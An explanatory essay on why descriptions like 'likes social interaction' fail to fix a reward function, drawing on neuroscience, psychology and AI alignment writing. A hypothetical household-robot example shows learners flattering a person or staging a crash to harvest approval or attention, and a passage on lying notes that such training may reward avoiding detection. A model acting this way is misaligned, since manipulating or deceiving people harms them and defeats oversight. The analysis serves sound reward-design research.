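# Why a psychological description of a social drive does not determine a reward function

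## Psychological descriptions of drives and reward functions

People usually describe a drive by what a creature seeks or avoids. They say that a dog likes company, a baby likes faces, or a teenager wants approval. These psychological-level descriptions let us predict much of the creature's behavior, but they leave out the signal or computation behind the liking. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, researchers instead describe motivation with a rule, called a reward function, that assigns a number to each situation. The program learns to act in ways that maximize the total. If animal brains learn in a broadly similar way, some such rule should underlie every innate liking. Physiologists have worked out much of the rule for hunger but far less of the rule for sociability, and "likes social interaction" is consistent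 with many rules that would produce quite different behavior.

Suppose a three-year-old girl leaves her toys whenever an adult comes into the room. When her aunt visits, the girl sits beside her, talks, shows her a drawing, and cries when she goes home. Everyone who knows the girl agrees that she likes company, but that description leaves open what about these visits makes her seek the next one. It could be eye contact, if some circuit in her brain responds to a pair of eyes pointed at her and to nothing else about the aunt. It could be attention, in which case an angry aunt would do nearly as well as a delighted one. It could be the aunt's approval of her or her drawing. Or it could be the aunt's happiness, which would please the girl even if it came from an unrelated phone call. The four usually occur together, because an aunt who smiles at a drawing is looking, attending, approving and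 happy at once.

Writers on AI also often conflate different social drives. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), a proposal for giving advanced AI an inbuilt morality, lists approval, affection, the desire to be with others and caring for others as sources of positive reinforcement in mammals. The list summarizes mammalian life well, but a programmer who had to implement it would find several different instructions in it.

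### Reward, value and drive

A reward function is the rule that turns what happens to a learner into a number, which its learning then works to increase. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give the standard form. At each moment $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, the learner takes an action $a_t$, and the reward function returns a number $r(s_t, a_t)$. Write $r_0$ for the first of these numbers, $r_1$ for the next, and so on up to the last, $r_T$. The learner's task is to find a policy, a way of choosing actions in each state, that on average makes this total as large as possible:

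$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner's goals depend on $r$, and the rest of the formula sets how far ahead it looks.

Small changes to $r$ can therefore have very large effects. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, gives an example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. If AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training makes it better at winning. With the signs swapped, the same training produces a program that is superb at losing.

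A value function is a learner's learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, explains this with games. A player finds out only at the end whether a sequence of moves was good, so reinforcement learning works backwards from the result and corrects the estimate for each position along the way. Similarly, when the girl runs to the door at the sound of her aunt's car, the sound need not be rewarding in itself; she may have learned that reward tends to follow it. An observer would say that she "likes" the sound in either case, which makes it harder to infer a reward function from her behaviour.

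An innate drive is a part of an animal's reward function that comes from its genes rather than from learning, such as pain being bad. Byrnes acknowledges that people dispute whether "reward function" is the right term for anything in a brain. Brains do not do reinforcement learning if the term means the particular algorithms that AI researchers now publish under that name. But it can also mean that creatures tend to repeat what has worked out well for them, an idea psychologists had long before computer scientists took it up. This broad sense is enough for the question about the girl.

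"Likes food" is as psychological a description as "likes company", but physiologists can also describe the mechanism behind hunger. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which promotes eating, and fat tissue releases leptin, which restrains it. Both act on the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, revised in 2025) summarizes what one population of neurons there seems to do. When the animal is under-nourished, these neurons produce a sensation of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and turn down fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. This is a simplification, which Byrnes hedges, but it is the right kind of description because it names a condition that the body can measure and indicates when food becomes rewarding, and experimenters can interfere with the individual steps. No one has a comparably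 good rule for human company, and it is unclear what would correspond to a full stomach.

### Proxies and distribution shift

A proxy is a measurable signal that stands in for the outcome a designer intended or evolution selected for. For example, a gosling that follows its mother is more likely to survive, but its genes cannot contain a picture of that particular goose. In Byrnes's retelling, the gosling fixes on a salient object that it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follows that object. In nature the object is nearly always the mother, but goslings raised apart from her have fixed on other animals, boots, and boxes.

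Byrnes sketches how this might work, though he says he has not checked the sketch closely against the literature. A crude detector in the bird's visual midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like during those few hours. Its signal trains a second circuit to recognise that object's specific appearance, and the training stops permanently after the critical period. From then on, the gosling gets reward for being near the object and looking at it. Among geese, "attached to its mother" describes the result well, even though no part of the mechanism corresponds to the word "mother".

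The boot is also an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a learner was trained in and those it later meets or creates. Dupoux and colleagues call this "domain mismatch" and argue that more training data alone cannot solve it, because real life keeps changing and always contains cases no one has seen before. A gosling follows a boot only if somebody puts one in front of it, but a capable learner, one that models people, plans ahead and finds options its designers did not think of, can cause the shift itself. If it gets reward from smiles, it may well find ways to get them that never came up while it was young and clumsy, and the difference between a smile and happiness then starts to matter a great deal.

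### Two gaps

Underdetermination occurs when a description or body of evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well. The girl's afternoon on the sofa underdetermines her reward because each of the four candidate rewards would produce it. Watching a hundred more such afternoons would do little to distinguish them, since the four signals would still occur together.

The gap between a psychological description and a reward function is easy to confuse with the gap between a reward function and the motives a learner ends up with. Suppose a neuroscientist established that a particular girl's reward function responds only to eye contact. We still would not know whether she will grow up devoted to a few friends, become a performer, or come to care about people for reasons that no longer have much to do with their eyes. That depends on what she experiences and how she makes sense of it.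 Equally, a perfect theory of how rewards shape character would be no use without a reward function to apply it to.

An example from Byrnes shows both gaps. "Negative reward for lying" sounds like a good idea and "negative reward for getting caught lying" sounds like a terrible one, but in practice they are the same rule, because the penalty can only arrive when something detects the lie. The programmer means to punish lying, but the code punishes only detected lies, which is the gap between description and reward function. The gap between reward function and motives concerns whether a machine trained on that code becomes honest or merely careful not to get caught.

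Most research does not try to translate psychological descriptions of drives into reward functions. Byrnes roughly estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it, and he sees a similar imbalance in the neuroscience that borders on AI. For many purposes this is harmless. A researcher who trains programs to play Go already has the reward function, and a psychologist who studies whether lonely people sleep badly doesn't need one. But some projects do depend on the translation from psychological description to reward function.

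### Heyes's starter kit

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, holds that culture has built most of what is special about human minds. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, a summary of her 2018 book, Heyes (2019) argues that imitation, language and the ability to read other people's minds are "cognitive gadgets" that children assemble through social interaction, much as they learn to read print, using learning mechanisms that other animals share. Genes contribute a starter kit of inherited tendencies, which is extensive but differs from a chimpanzee's only by small adjustments. Because the adjustments are small, more depends on exactly what they are.

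The kit covers emotion and motivation, attention, and general cognition. Heyes puts two things under emotion and motivation. One is social tolerance, which means that modern humans are less aggressive towards one another than their primate ancestors were. Her evidence includes skulls, whose faces have become more feminine in shape over the last 200,000 years. Together with studies of domesticated animals, this suggests that evolution favoured lower activity of androgens, the hormones that include testosterone. This tolerance explains how a child can come close to many different adults without a fight, but not why she would want to.

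Heyes says little about social motivation in the précis. She writes that humans are more inclined than their ancestors "to seek and value social rewards", which restates the question of what those rewards are. Her one more specific suggestion is that humans have an exaggerated inborn tendency to enjoy "response-contingent stimulation", meaning events that their own actions predict or control. She adds that increased activity of oxytocin, a signalling molecule in the brain, may be the cause. *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology* (Nichols, Moll and Mackey, 2019), a critical review of Heyes's book, summarises the chapter on the starter kit and reports the same short list and the same explanation of social motivation.

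Response-contingent stimulation is the closest thing in the kit to a reward function. A circuit could check whether something happened shortly after the baby acted, but nothing about that check is social. Heyes says that the events are typically social in origin, and Nichols and colleagues note that the thing which responds may be animate or inanimate, so a rattle would qualify. In most nurseries, adults respond to a baby far more than objects do, so a baby with this reward would seek them out. If she were surrounded by sufficiently responsive machines, she might seek those instead. A molecule such as oxytocin could strengthen a drive regardless of what the drive responds to.

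Her account of attention is much more detailed. Newborns turn their heads to follow a triangle of dark blobs arranged like a face for longer than they follow the same triangle upside down. They suck harder to hear speech than to hear synthetic sounds with a similar pitch contour. By three months they prefer human faces to those of other primates, and by four months they prefer human faces that make direct eye contact. At two to four months they begin to direct their attention to whatever lies in front of a pair of moving eyes, and later in the first year they do so more readily when the adult has looked at them first. Several of these findings, especially the one about the blobs, come close to specifying a signal. But a tendency to look at something does not establish that seeing it is rewarding. The sucking result is more suggestive of a reward, because the baby acts in order to hear the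 sound.

Heyes then argues that following a gaze requires no further inherited machinery. Reinforcement learning can build the skill on top of the simple face preference, provided that social rewards are more likely after direct eye contact than after a glimpse of averted eyes. This explanation is simple and may be right, but it assumes the social rewards without explaining where they come from.

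The rest of the kit is general cognition. Compared with other apes, humans probably form associations faster, learn more of them in parallel, and tie them more readily to particular contexts. They also have stronger working memory and self-control. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2024) makes the same division, attributing people's compliance with social norms partly to implicit processes that are inherited and general-purpose, and partly to explicit processes that children construct from their culture.

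Nichols and colleagues complain that Heyes is too mechanistic because she breaks social life down into stimulus and response and overlooks the other person. One could make nearly the opposite complaint about her treatment of social reward, which leaves out the mechanism where it would be most useful. She could fairly reply that a coarse description of temperament is enough for her argument against the view that humans inherit specialised modules for language or mind reading. She could also say that culture makes the details unimportant. Yet by her own account, social motivation inclines children to think and act in whatever way brings social rewards, so a child who finds any attention rewarding would be open to rather different lessons from a child who finds approval rewarding.

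### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes studies brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns by methods like the brain's. He needs to translate psychological descriptions of drives into a reward function because programmers would have to write that function. He hopes to find out how the human reward function produces compassion and norm-following, to the extent that it does, and to use some of what he learns in designing the AI's.

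He divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing nothing and builds a model of the world over a lifetime by finding patterns in its sensory input, then patterns in those patterns. The steering subsystem, which consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits, including the innate drives, and issues the rewards. It also has some crude senses of its own that can detect a large animal or something face-like nearby, and it receives a limited set of learned predictions from the cortex, such as that the current situation is dangerous. In an artificial version, training would fill in the learning subsystem and programmers would write the steering subsystem.

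This division makes social drives hard to build. Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, who says something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid, and it stings. His knowledge of Rita, of politics and of what people imply by their remarks is all in the learned model, as a pattern of activity among neurons whose meaning depends on his own history. The genome cannot specify a connection to "Rita thinks I'm stupid", so it is unclear how a circuit that genes laid down before he was born comes to react to that pattern. Learning is not a sufficient explanation, because it needs a signal that indicates when the connection is right, and that signal is what has to be explained. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem.

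The puzzle depends on Byrnes's premise that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, and he grants that a sceptic could take the puzzle as a reason to reject the premise. Anyone who keeps the premise faces a serious constraint when translating psychological descriptions into reward functions. "Reward her when her aunt thinks well of her" is not yet a reward function, because it refers to the aunt's opinion and the steering subsystem has no direct access to opinions. Byrnes's own favourite example, a "drive to feel liked / admired", is not yet a reward function either, for the same reason. He is confident that the drive is innate, partly because children crave admiration so early and its strength varies so much from person to person, but he uses the phrase as a name for what needs explaining.

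### LeCun's intrinsic cost

LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sets out a design for human-like AI. Byrnes (2023) quotes its passages on motivation in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. They centre on an "intrinsic cost" module, which computes a single number for the agent's momentary discomfort. The agent acts to keep this number low over the long run, so the cost is a reward function with the sign reversed. A separate, trainable critic predicts future cost, so it serves as a value function. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost module to stay as the programmers designed it, closed to both learning and outside modification, so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift.

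Some of the drives he proposes for a robot can be measured with commercially available sensors. "Pain" covers things like excessive force on the body, and "hunger" covers a low level in the power source. He describes the social drives only at the psychological level, in a few phrases of a long paper. The agent might feel good when interacting with humans or when perceiving joy in people nearby. It might also seek human company, find praise rewarding, and find people's pain unpleasant.

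"Company" could mean a human shape in the camera image, a human voice within range, or a person who has chosen to stay. A robot that locks the front door to keep people inside can meet the first two definitions without meeting the third. "Praise" could mean certain words, a warm tone, or a sincere belief that the robot did well. A recording can supply the words and the tone without the belief. "Pain" could mean a grimace, a cry, or an experience that the sufferer tries to hide. If the module responds to grimaces, hidden pain does not reduce the robot's reward. Joy has the same problem, because a smile is only a proxy for it. "Interacting" leaves open whether an argument counts.

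Rita's problem also applies to LeCun's module, which takes its input from perception and a world model, both of which learn. LeCun wants the module's rules fixed in advance, but a rule would have to pick out "human in pain" from a representation that did not exist when the programmer wrote the rule. To assess the list, Byrnes had to invent his own scoring scheme, and he concluded that a machine built on it would probably end up with strange and dangerous motives. LeCun's paper, however, is a vision paper and only sketches most components.

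LeCun returned to the subject after Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, suggested in August 2025 giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would protect people (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*). LeCun answered on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own long-standing proposal to build systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, subject to hardwired guardrails. According to The Decoder, his examples of guardrails were subservience to humans and empathy, along with many low-level rules, such as not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. TechSpot's report, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, quotes him calling these guardrails the AI equivalent of instincts or drives. A programmer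 could start implementing the rule about the arm now, but "empathy" is vaguer than even the 2022 phrases, which at least mentioned joy and pain.

LeCun's 2026 publications are more precise about other drives. Dupoux and colleagues write that the rewards in learning through action may be external or internal, and they list curiosity, novelty and empowerment (roughly, the agent's influence over what happens next) as internal sources. They concede that this kind of learning depends on well-specified reward functions, which are rarely available in natural settings. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun describes curiosity almost as an algorithm. The system predicts the outcome of an action and estimates how reliable that prediction is. If the prediction seems unreliable, the system should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. He compares this to infants of about eight months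 who keep dropping toys from a highchair to watch them fall. He gives no similar account of company, praise or empathy in the interview.

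## What psychologists and neuroscientists have measured as social reward

Psychologists and neuroscientists have published hundreds of experiments on "social reward", but each experimenter has to choose a stimulus in advance, and they have chosen very different ones. A programmer who found LeCun's phrases too vague may therefore not find a single reward signal in this research.

### What experimenters present

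In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues inferred what researchers mean by "social reward" from the experiments those researchers ran. They preregistered their plan, then searched for experiments published up to 18 May 2022 in which the researchers themselves called a stimulus or measure a "social reward". They found 384 studies, 276 on humans and 108 on other animals (mostly rodents), with 42,118 human and animal subjects in total.

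The most common social reward in the human studies was feedback on how well the participant had done a task, used in 51% of them. Faces appeared in 49%, smiles in 39%, and feedback on the participant as a person in 22%. These categories overlap because feedback was often given as a smiling face. Gestures of approval such as a thumbs-up appeared in 13%, status in 8%, closeness to someone in 7%, and the participant's own acts of kindness in 5%. Most of these rewards were presented on a screen. In a typical experiment, the participant did a small task and then saw a stranger's smiling face for a couple of seconds.

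A rat in a study of social reward usually got another rat. The two could sniff, groom, huddle or play, often for ten minutes or more. The review's figures show how little the two literatures have in common:

| | Human studies | Animal studies |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction was the reward | 17% | 80% |
| Another individual was physically present | 15% | 95% |
| Both parties acted and received | 17% | 82% |
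| The subject only received | 60% | 8% |
| The subject only watched | 16% | 11% |
| The subject only gave | 3% | 2% |
| Median duration of the reward | about 2 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Researchers measured learning | 14% | 56% |
| Researchers measured brain activity as the reward arrived | 44% | 13% |

These experiments bear on different candidate rewards. A photograph of a face comes closest to testing eye contact, and praise for a task comes closest to testing approval. Giving money to a stranger might test whether other people's wellbeing is rewarding, but very few studies did anything similar. In some of the few animal studies where the subject only gave, it helped another animal, and in others it behaved aggressively. The ordinary rat experiment offers touch, smell, warmth, play and attention together, so we can't tell from a rat's preference for company which of them it wanted.

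Researchers also differ in how they establish that a stimulus is rewarding. About a third of the animal studies tested whether the animal came to prefer a place or object it had learned to associate with company, and others counted how often it pressed a lever to reach a companion. These tests fit the definition of reward fairly well, since the animal changes its behaviour to get more of something. Human studies relied more on brain activity and pleasantness ratings. Stijovic and colleagues observe that researchers often either assume that a stimulus rewards people or cite earlier brain scans as justification.

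The team proposes classifying social rewards along two dimensions, immediacy and intimacy. Immediacy is how much the participant takes part in a live exchange, from observing a picture to frequent back-and-forth. Intimacy here means sensory richness, from a single sense with nobody present to several senses with someone in the room. A photograph of a smile is low on both dimensions, a face-to-face conversation is high on both, and a fast online ball-tossing game is high in immediacy but low in intimacy.

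The dimensions would help researchers make human and animal experiments more comparable, but they do not specify a reward. As the team acknowledges, the dimensions apply to any social stimulus and measure how strongly another person's presence comes across, whether or not the encounter is pleasant. A stranger who shouts insults from a foot away therefore scores as high as an affectionate friend.

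The review team searched only for "social reward", which missed most publications on "social incentive" or "social reinforcement". They did not grade the studies or pool their results. The percentages therefore show how researchers use the phrase "social reward", and some stimuli may be popular because they are easy to show inside a scanner.

### Innate or learned, alone or with someone

The review also describes a disagreement over whether social rewards are primary or secondary. Primary rewards belong to the reward function, whereas secondary rewards, such as money, get their appeal from the value function through association with something else. Researchers who think some social rewards are primary cite newborns' preferences for happy faces and touch, and nerve fibres specialised for gentle stroking. Others hold that people become rewarding because they meet needs such as food and shelter.

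If social reward is learned, as the sceptics argue, a programmer might not need a social term in the reward function, because a baby rewarded only for food and warmth would learn to value whoever supplied them. If the sceptics are wrong, the programmer must find out which social signals are innately rewarding. Stroking may be innately rewarding and praise not, in which case the question of whether "social reward" is primary has no single answer.

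Researchers also disagree about whether a social reward requires a real or imagined interaction. Some think that a basic cue such as a smile can be rewarding by itself. Matyjek, Meliss and colleagues (2020), in *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards*, argue that a smile on a screen rewards a participant only if she at least partly believes that it responds to something she did. They mention an experiment in which a green tick served as the social reward because participants took it to mean that someone had accepted them.

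Stijovic and colleagues cite evidence that people enjoy an interaction more, and show more activity in reward-related brain regions, when they think their partner is a person and not a computer. This shows that the belief adds to the reward, though a smile alone might still be slightly rewarding. If the belief accounts for most of the reward, the programmer again faces the problem from Byrnes's example of Rita. A detector for upturned mouths would be much easier to build, but it would not respond to the tick.

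Matyjek and colleagues also warn against reading too much into comparisons between smiles and money. Rewards can differ in eight ways besides being social:

- primacy (innate or learned)
- temporal proximity (now or later)
- duration
- familiarity
- source (from within the person or from outside)
- tangibility
- naturalness (a real smile or a symbol)
- magnitude

A smile in an experiment is immediate, brief and intangible, while money usually arrives after the session and lasts. If the brain responds differently to the two, any of these differences could be the reason.

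*Characterizing the mechanisms of social connection* (Delgado, Fareri and Chang, 2023) reviews brain-scan studies in which the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is central to reward, responds to approval, cooperative games and happy memories of time with friends. The striatum also responds to money, in partly overlapping areas. People learn to value money, so the striatum must respond to things whose value is learned. A response to a smile therefore shows that the person values it, but not whether the smile is in the reward function or only in the value function.

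### Kindness, cruelty and parties

Another approach is to ask people what they enjoy about other people. Foulkes, Viding and colleagues (2014) built the *Social Reward Questionnaire (SRQ)* from a long list of possible social rewards, including affection, being admired, leadership and cruelty. They turned these into statements beginning "I enjoy", and 305 people recruited online rated 75 of them. The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, and cut the list to 23 statements in six groups. Answers from a second sample of 505 people fitted the same six groups well.

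The groups are admiration, prosocial interactions (such as treating others fairly), sociability (such as going to parties), sexual relationships, passivity (letting others decide) and "negative social potency", which is the enjoyment of being cruel to people or using them. Few people agreed with the statements in this last group, such as "I enjoy embarrassing others". Its average score was about 2 out of 7, compared with about 6 for prosocial interactions.

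People who enjoyed kindness tended not to enjoy cruelty, with a correlation of −0.56. (A correlation of −1 means that one score always falls as the other rises, 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means that the scores always rise together.) Foulkes and colleagues note that this correlation is not strong enough to treat enjoyment of kindness and enjoyment of cruelty as opposite ends of one scale. The correlation between sociability and cruelty, which matters more here, was 0.02, so knowing that someone loves parties and group activities tells you almost nothing about whether they enjoy humiliating people.

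The same 505 people also answered questions about psychopathic traits, such as lack of empathy, manipulativeness and impulsivity, which vary by degree in the general population. Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014) report in *Inverted Social Reward* that the total psychopathy score correlated at 0.70 with the enjoyment of cruelty and at −0.45 with the enjoyment of prosocial interactions, but at only 0.08 with sociability. People with many of these traits reported liking group activities about as much as everyone else, so "likes social interaction" would describe many of them.

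The result for cruelty held up better than the result for kindness. Among 110 men tested in London, the correlation with cruelty was 0.58, but the correlation with kindness shrank to −0.19 and was reliable only for traits related to lack of empathy. These findings also depend on people's willingness to admit to strangers that they enjoy being cruel. And "enjoys cruelty" is itself a psychological description. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the reward comes from the victim's pain or from the power to cause it, and these would be different reward functions.

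The London men also did a reaction-time task in which they pressed a key quickly to win points marked with either a pound sign or Facebook's "Like" symbol. The more manipulative men were faster for Likes relative to pounds, but manipulative traits did not reliably predict speed for either symbol alone. The researchers suggest that manipulative people especially value approval. However, the points earned no money and the Likes did not come from other people, so the "social reward" came entirely from what the men had learned to associate with the symbol.

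### Eye contact and the dispute over autism

In 2012 Coralie Chevallier and colleagues set out the social motivation theory of autism, which attributes the social difficulties of autistic people to a reduced drive to engage with others. *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* summarises the theory as dividing social motivation into three parts: orienting towards people, finding interaction rewarding, and working to maintain relationships. The theory's supporters point out that autistic people look less at eyes and mouths in pictures and report less pleasure from friendship on questionnaires.

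Jaswal and Akhtar (2018), in *Being versus appearing socially uninterested*, argue against inferring low social interest from unusual behaviour. They offer other explanations for little eye contact, infrequent pointing, repetitive movements, and echolalia (repeating other people's words). They also note that many autistic people say they want company. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* highlights another part of their argument, that social motivation does not depend on one person alone. If a father thinks his son is indifferent because he looks away, and so approaches him less, the boy will have fewer chances to show interest.

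A toy reward function shows why the step from eye contact to social interest is unsafe. Let $E$ be 1 when a child is looking into someone's eyes and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be 1 when she is in company and 0 otherwise. Suppose that her reward is

$$r = w_E E + w_C C - dE$$

where $w_E$ is how rewarding she finds eye contact, $w_C$ is how rewarding she finds company, and $d$ is how uncomfortable eye contact makes her. If she can look away without losing the company, she will do so whenever $d$ is larger than $w_E$, no matter how large $w_C$ is. A scientist who infers from her gaze that she has little social interest has assumed that eye contact is the reward that matters, or at least that it rises and falls with the others.

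*Social motivation in autism*, a hostile critique of Jaswal and Akhtar, agrees with them that many autistic people find eye contact aversive. Researchers still use gaze as evidence, and *Translational research approach to social orienting deficits in autism* presents eye-tracking as support for the social motivation theory.

More direct tests of reward have had mixed results. *From early markers to neuro-developmental mechanisms of autism* reports that a few studies found weaker brain responses to social rewards in autistic people, but it also cites an experiment in which autistic children put as much effort as other children into seeing faces on a computer. *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* cites a meta-analysis of brain scans that found differences in how autistic people process non-social rewards too. If so, part of the difference may lie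 in how the brain handles reward in general, and the social terms of the reward function might be much the same in autistic and non-autistic people.

None of this shows that autistic people have typical social rewards. An autistic person who says she wants friends gives good evidence that "likes social interaction" is true of her, which is enough to refute the claim that autistic people in general lack social interest. But it does not reveal what she finds rewarding about friends, and her reward signal could still differ from her neighbour's. Many of the other researchers who published responses to the article called for more systematic study of autistic people's own perspectives, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Jaswal added that autistic and non-autistic people should "learn more about each other's social goals and social signals". The distinction is useful because people can share a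 goal and signal it differently.

### Could one drive explain all the measures?

Different measures can reflect the same drive. Researchers can measure a rat's hunger by how much it eats, how fast it runs towards food or how often it presses a lever, and hunger influences all three. Sociability could work the same way. *Quantifying latent social motivation and its associations with joint attention and language*, a study of infants, treats looking at people, enjoying them and seeking them out as signs of a single motivation.

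Correlations between measures can test this idea. Suppose that one drive, $D$, lies behind every measure, so that a person's score on measure $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i D + e_i$$

$\lambda_i$ is how strongly measure $i$ reflects the drive, and $e_i$ is everything else that affects the score. If the scores are standardized and the $e_i$ are uncorrelated across measures, the correlation between measures $i$ and $j$ is $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. This restricts which sets of correlations are possible.

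A single drive, at least in this simple form, cannot account for the questionnaire's scales for enjoying admiration, kindness and cruelty. The correlation between enjoying admiration and enjoying kindness was 0.35, and the correlation between enjoying kindness and enjoying cruelty was −0.56. Under the one-drive model, their product, about −0.20, equals the correlation between admiration and cruelty multiplied by $\lambda^2$ for kindness. Since $\lambda^2$ cannot be more than 1, the correlation between admiration and cruelty would have to be −0.20 or lower. Foulkes and colleagues found −0.03, and with 505 people the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

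This still does not count the innate rewards, because the questionnaire measures what adults have come to enjoy. Two sisters might have attention as their only innate social reward. If one learns to get it by telling jokes and the other by tormenting their brother, they would give very different answers about kindness and cruelty even though they have the same reward function.

Positive correlations can also mislead. *Age and Gender Effects in Sensitivity to Social Rewards in Adolescents*, a study of Dutch adolescents and young adults, found that every kind of social reward on its questionnaire was related to a general drive to pursue rewards. Someone who pursues all rewards keenly will score high on several social measures even if separate innate circuits underlie them, and so will someone who tends to choose high numbers on questionnaires.

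The case for a single drive would be stronger if different types of social reward measure correlated more strongly with one another than with measures of non-social reward. *Associations between age, social reward processing and social anxiety symptoms* describes a small test of this kind. The researchers predicted that how much people said they enjoyed admiration would correlate with their performance in a task with Facebook Likes, but not in a similar task with money. To test for a general social drive, researchers would extend this to praise, touch, company and other people's happiness, and check whether the people who work hardest for one also work hardest for the rest, after adjusting for how hard they work for money.

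Differences between people are indirect evidence about the mechanism inside any one of them. Changing the supposed drive and seeing which behaviours change together would be more informative, and researchers have begun to do this by isolating mice. If a day alone made an animal seek touch but didn't change its interest in the sight of other animals, it would be hard to argue that a single drive produces both behaviours, however well they had correlated before.

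## Why the same behaviour fits many reward functions

An invented example shows that the candidate rewards can favour exactly the same behaviour in ordinary situations but different behaviour once the learner has more options.

### Seven options

A household robot is a better example here than the three-year-old because it can do things she can't yet. Suppose it lives with one person and has a free afternoon. Each column of the table is a candidate for the robot's whole reward function, and each number is the reward an act would bring under that candidate.

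| Act | Eye contact | Attention | Approval | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sit nearby | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Play together | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Loop a video of faces | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break a vase | 4 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| Flatter the person | 3 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Repair the heating while the person is out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The video scores 6 for eye contact because a simple eye detector responds to eyes on a screen, and 0 for everything else because nobody is there. A broken vase makes the person run over, stare at the robot and think about nothing else, but they are angry and have lost a vase. Flattery wins more approval than a game does but leaves the person slightly worse off, perhaps because they now believe their novel is ready to submit. After the repair, the person comes home to a warm house but doesn't know why it is warm.

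A robot that can manage only the first three acts will play, whichever of the four rewards it has, and it will rank the three acts in the same order and by the same margins. A robot that can manage all seven will loop the video if its reward is eye contact, break the vase if it is attention, flatter the person if it is approval, and repair the heating if it is wellbeing. Its reward function is unchanged, but it can now work a video player, predict what follows a crash in the next room, guess what the person longs to hear, or understand a boiler. The four rewards therefore produce the same behaviour while the robot is less capable, which is also when a mistake would be easiest to correct.

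These scores were chosen to give each column a different top scorer, so they show that the situation is possible but not how common it is. But the example needs only the modest assumption that each signal has some source that produces a lot of it and little of the others.

### Mixing the candidates

The natural reply is to mix the rewards. Mammals presumably don't run on a single social signal, and a programmer needn't choose a single one either. Let $E$, $A$, $P$ and $W$ be an act's scores for eye contact, attention, approval and wellbeing. A mixture is

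$$r = w_E E + w_A A + w_P P + w_W W$$

where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The next table gives the results for two mixtures, with the weights in the same order as the columns above.

| Act | Equal weights | Weights 0 / 0.2 / 0.7 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the person | 0 | 0 |
| Sit nearby | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Play together | **3.0** | 3.0 |
| Loop a video of faces | 1.5 | 0 |
| Break a vase | 1.25 | −0.6 |
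| Flatter the person | 2.5 | **4.0** |
| Repair the heating while the person is out | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Equal weights work well. Play scores 3.0, compared with 2.5 for flattery and much less for the video and the vase. An act that earns a lot from one signal and little from the rest can now score lower than an act that earns a fair amount from all four. But the robot in the last column also has a mixed reward, and it flatters, because flattery scores 4.0 and play scores 3.0.

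Flattery and play bring equal amounts of eye contact and attention, so those two weights drop out when we compare them:

$$r(\text{flatter}) - r(\text{play}) = 2w_P - 4w_W$$

Flattery beats play whenever approval has more than twice the weight of wellbeing. If all mixtures are equally likely, this happens in a third of them. That figure depends on invented scores, so it doesn't apply to real robots or children. Still, the example shows that including wellbeing in the mixture is not enough, because its weight must also be large enough relative to the weight on approval.

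Neither the description "likes social interaction" nor the clumsy robot's behaviour determines the weights. Each of the robot's three acts has the same score in all four columns, so every possible mixture scores them 0, 1 and 3, and no amount of observation would reveal anything about the weights.

The effect of equal weights also depends on the choice of units, because no natural unit makes a minute of eye contact equal to a minute of approval. If the weights stay equal, counting approval in units half as large doubles its influence, which can change the robot's preferences a great deal. Doubling the whole reward function would leave them unchanged.

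A mixture can also use the lowest of the four scores instead of their sum. A cautious designer might choose this because it rules out any act that does badly on one of them. Play then scores highest, at 3, and flattery drops to −1. However, the repair drops to 0, the same as ignoring the person, because nobody looks at the robot or thanks it. People could reasonably argue about whether that is a good trade-off, but they would be arguing about what the designer wants, and the original phrase would not help settle that.

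### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Computer scientists study the general problem as inverse reinforcement learning, the task of finding the reward function behind a given policy. Ng and Russell (2000) suggest in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that researchers could use it to discover what reward an animal or other natural system is optimising. The result depends heavily on the dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state.

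Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions makes any given policy optimal. The most awkward member of the set is the reward function that is zero everywhere. Whatever the learner does, its total is

$$0 + \gamma \cdot 0 + \gamma^2 \cdot 0 + \dots = 0$$

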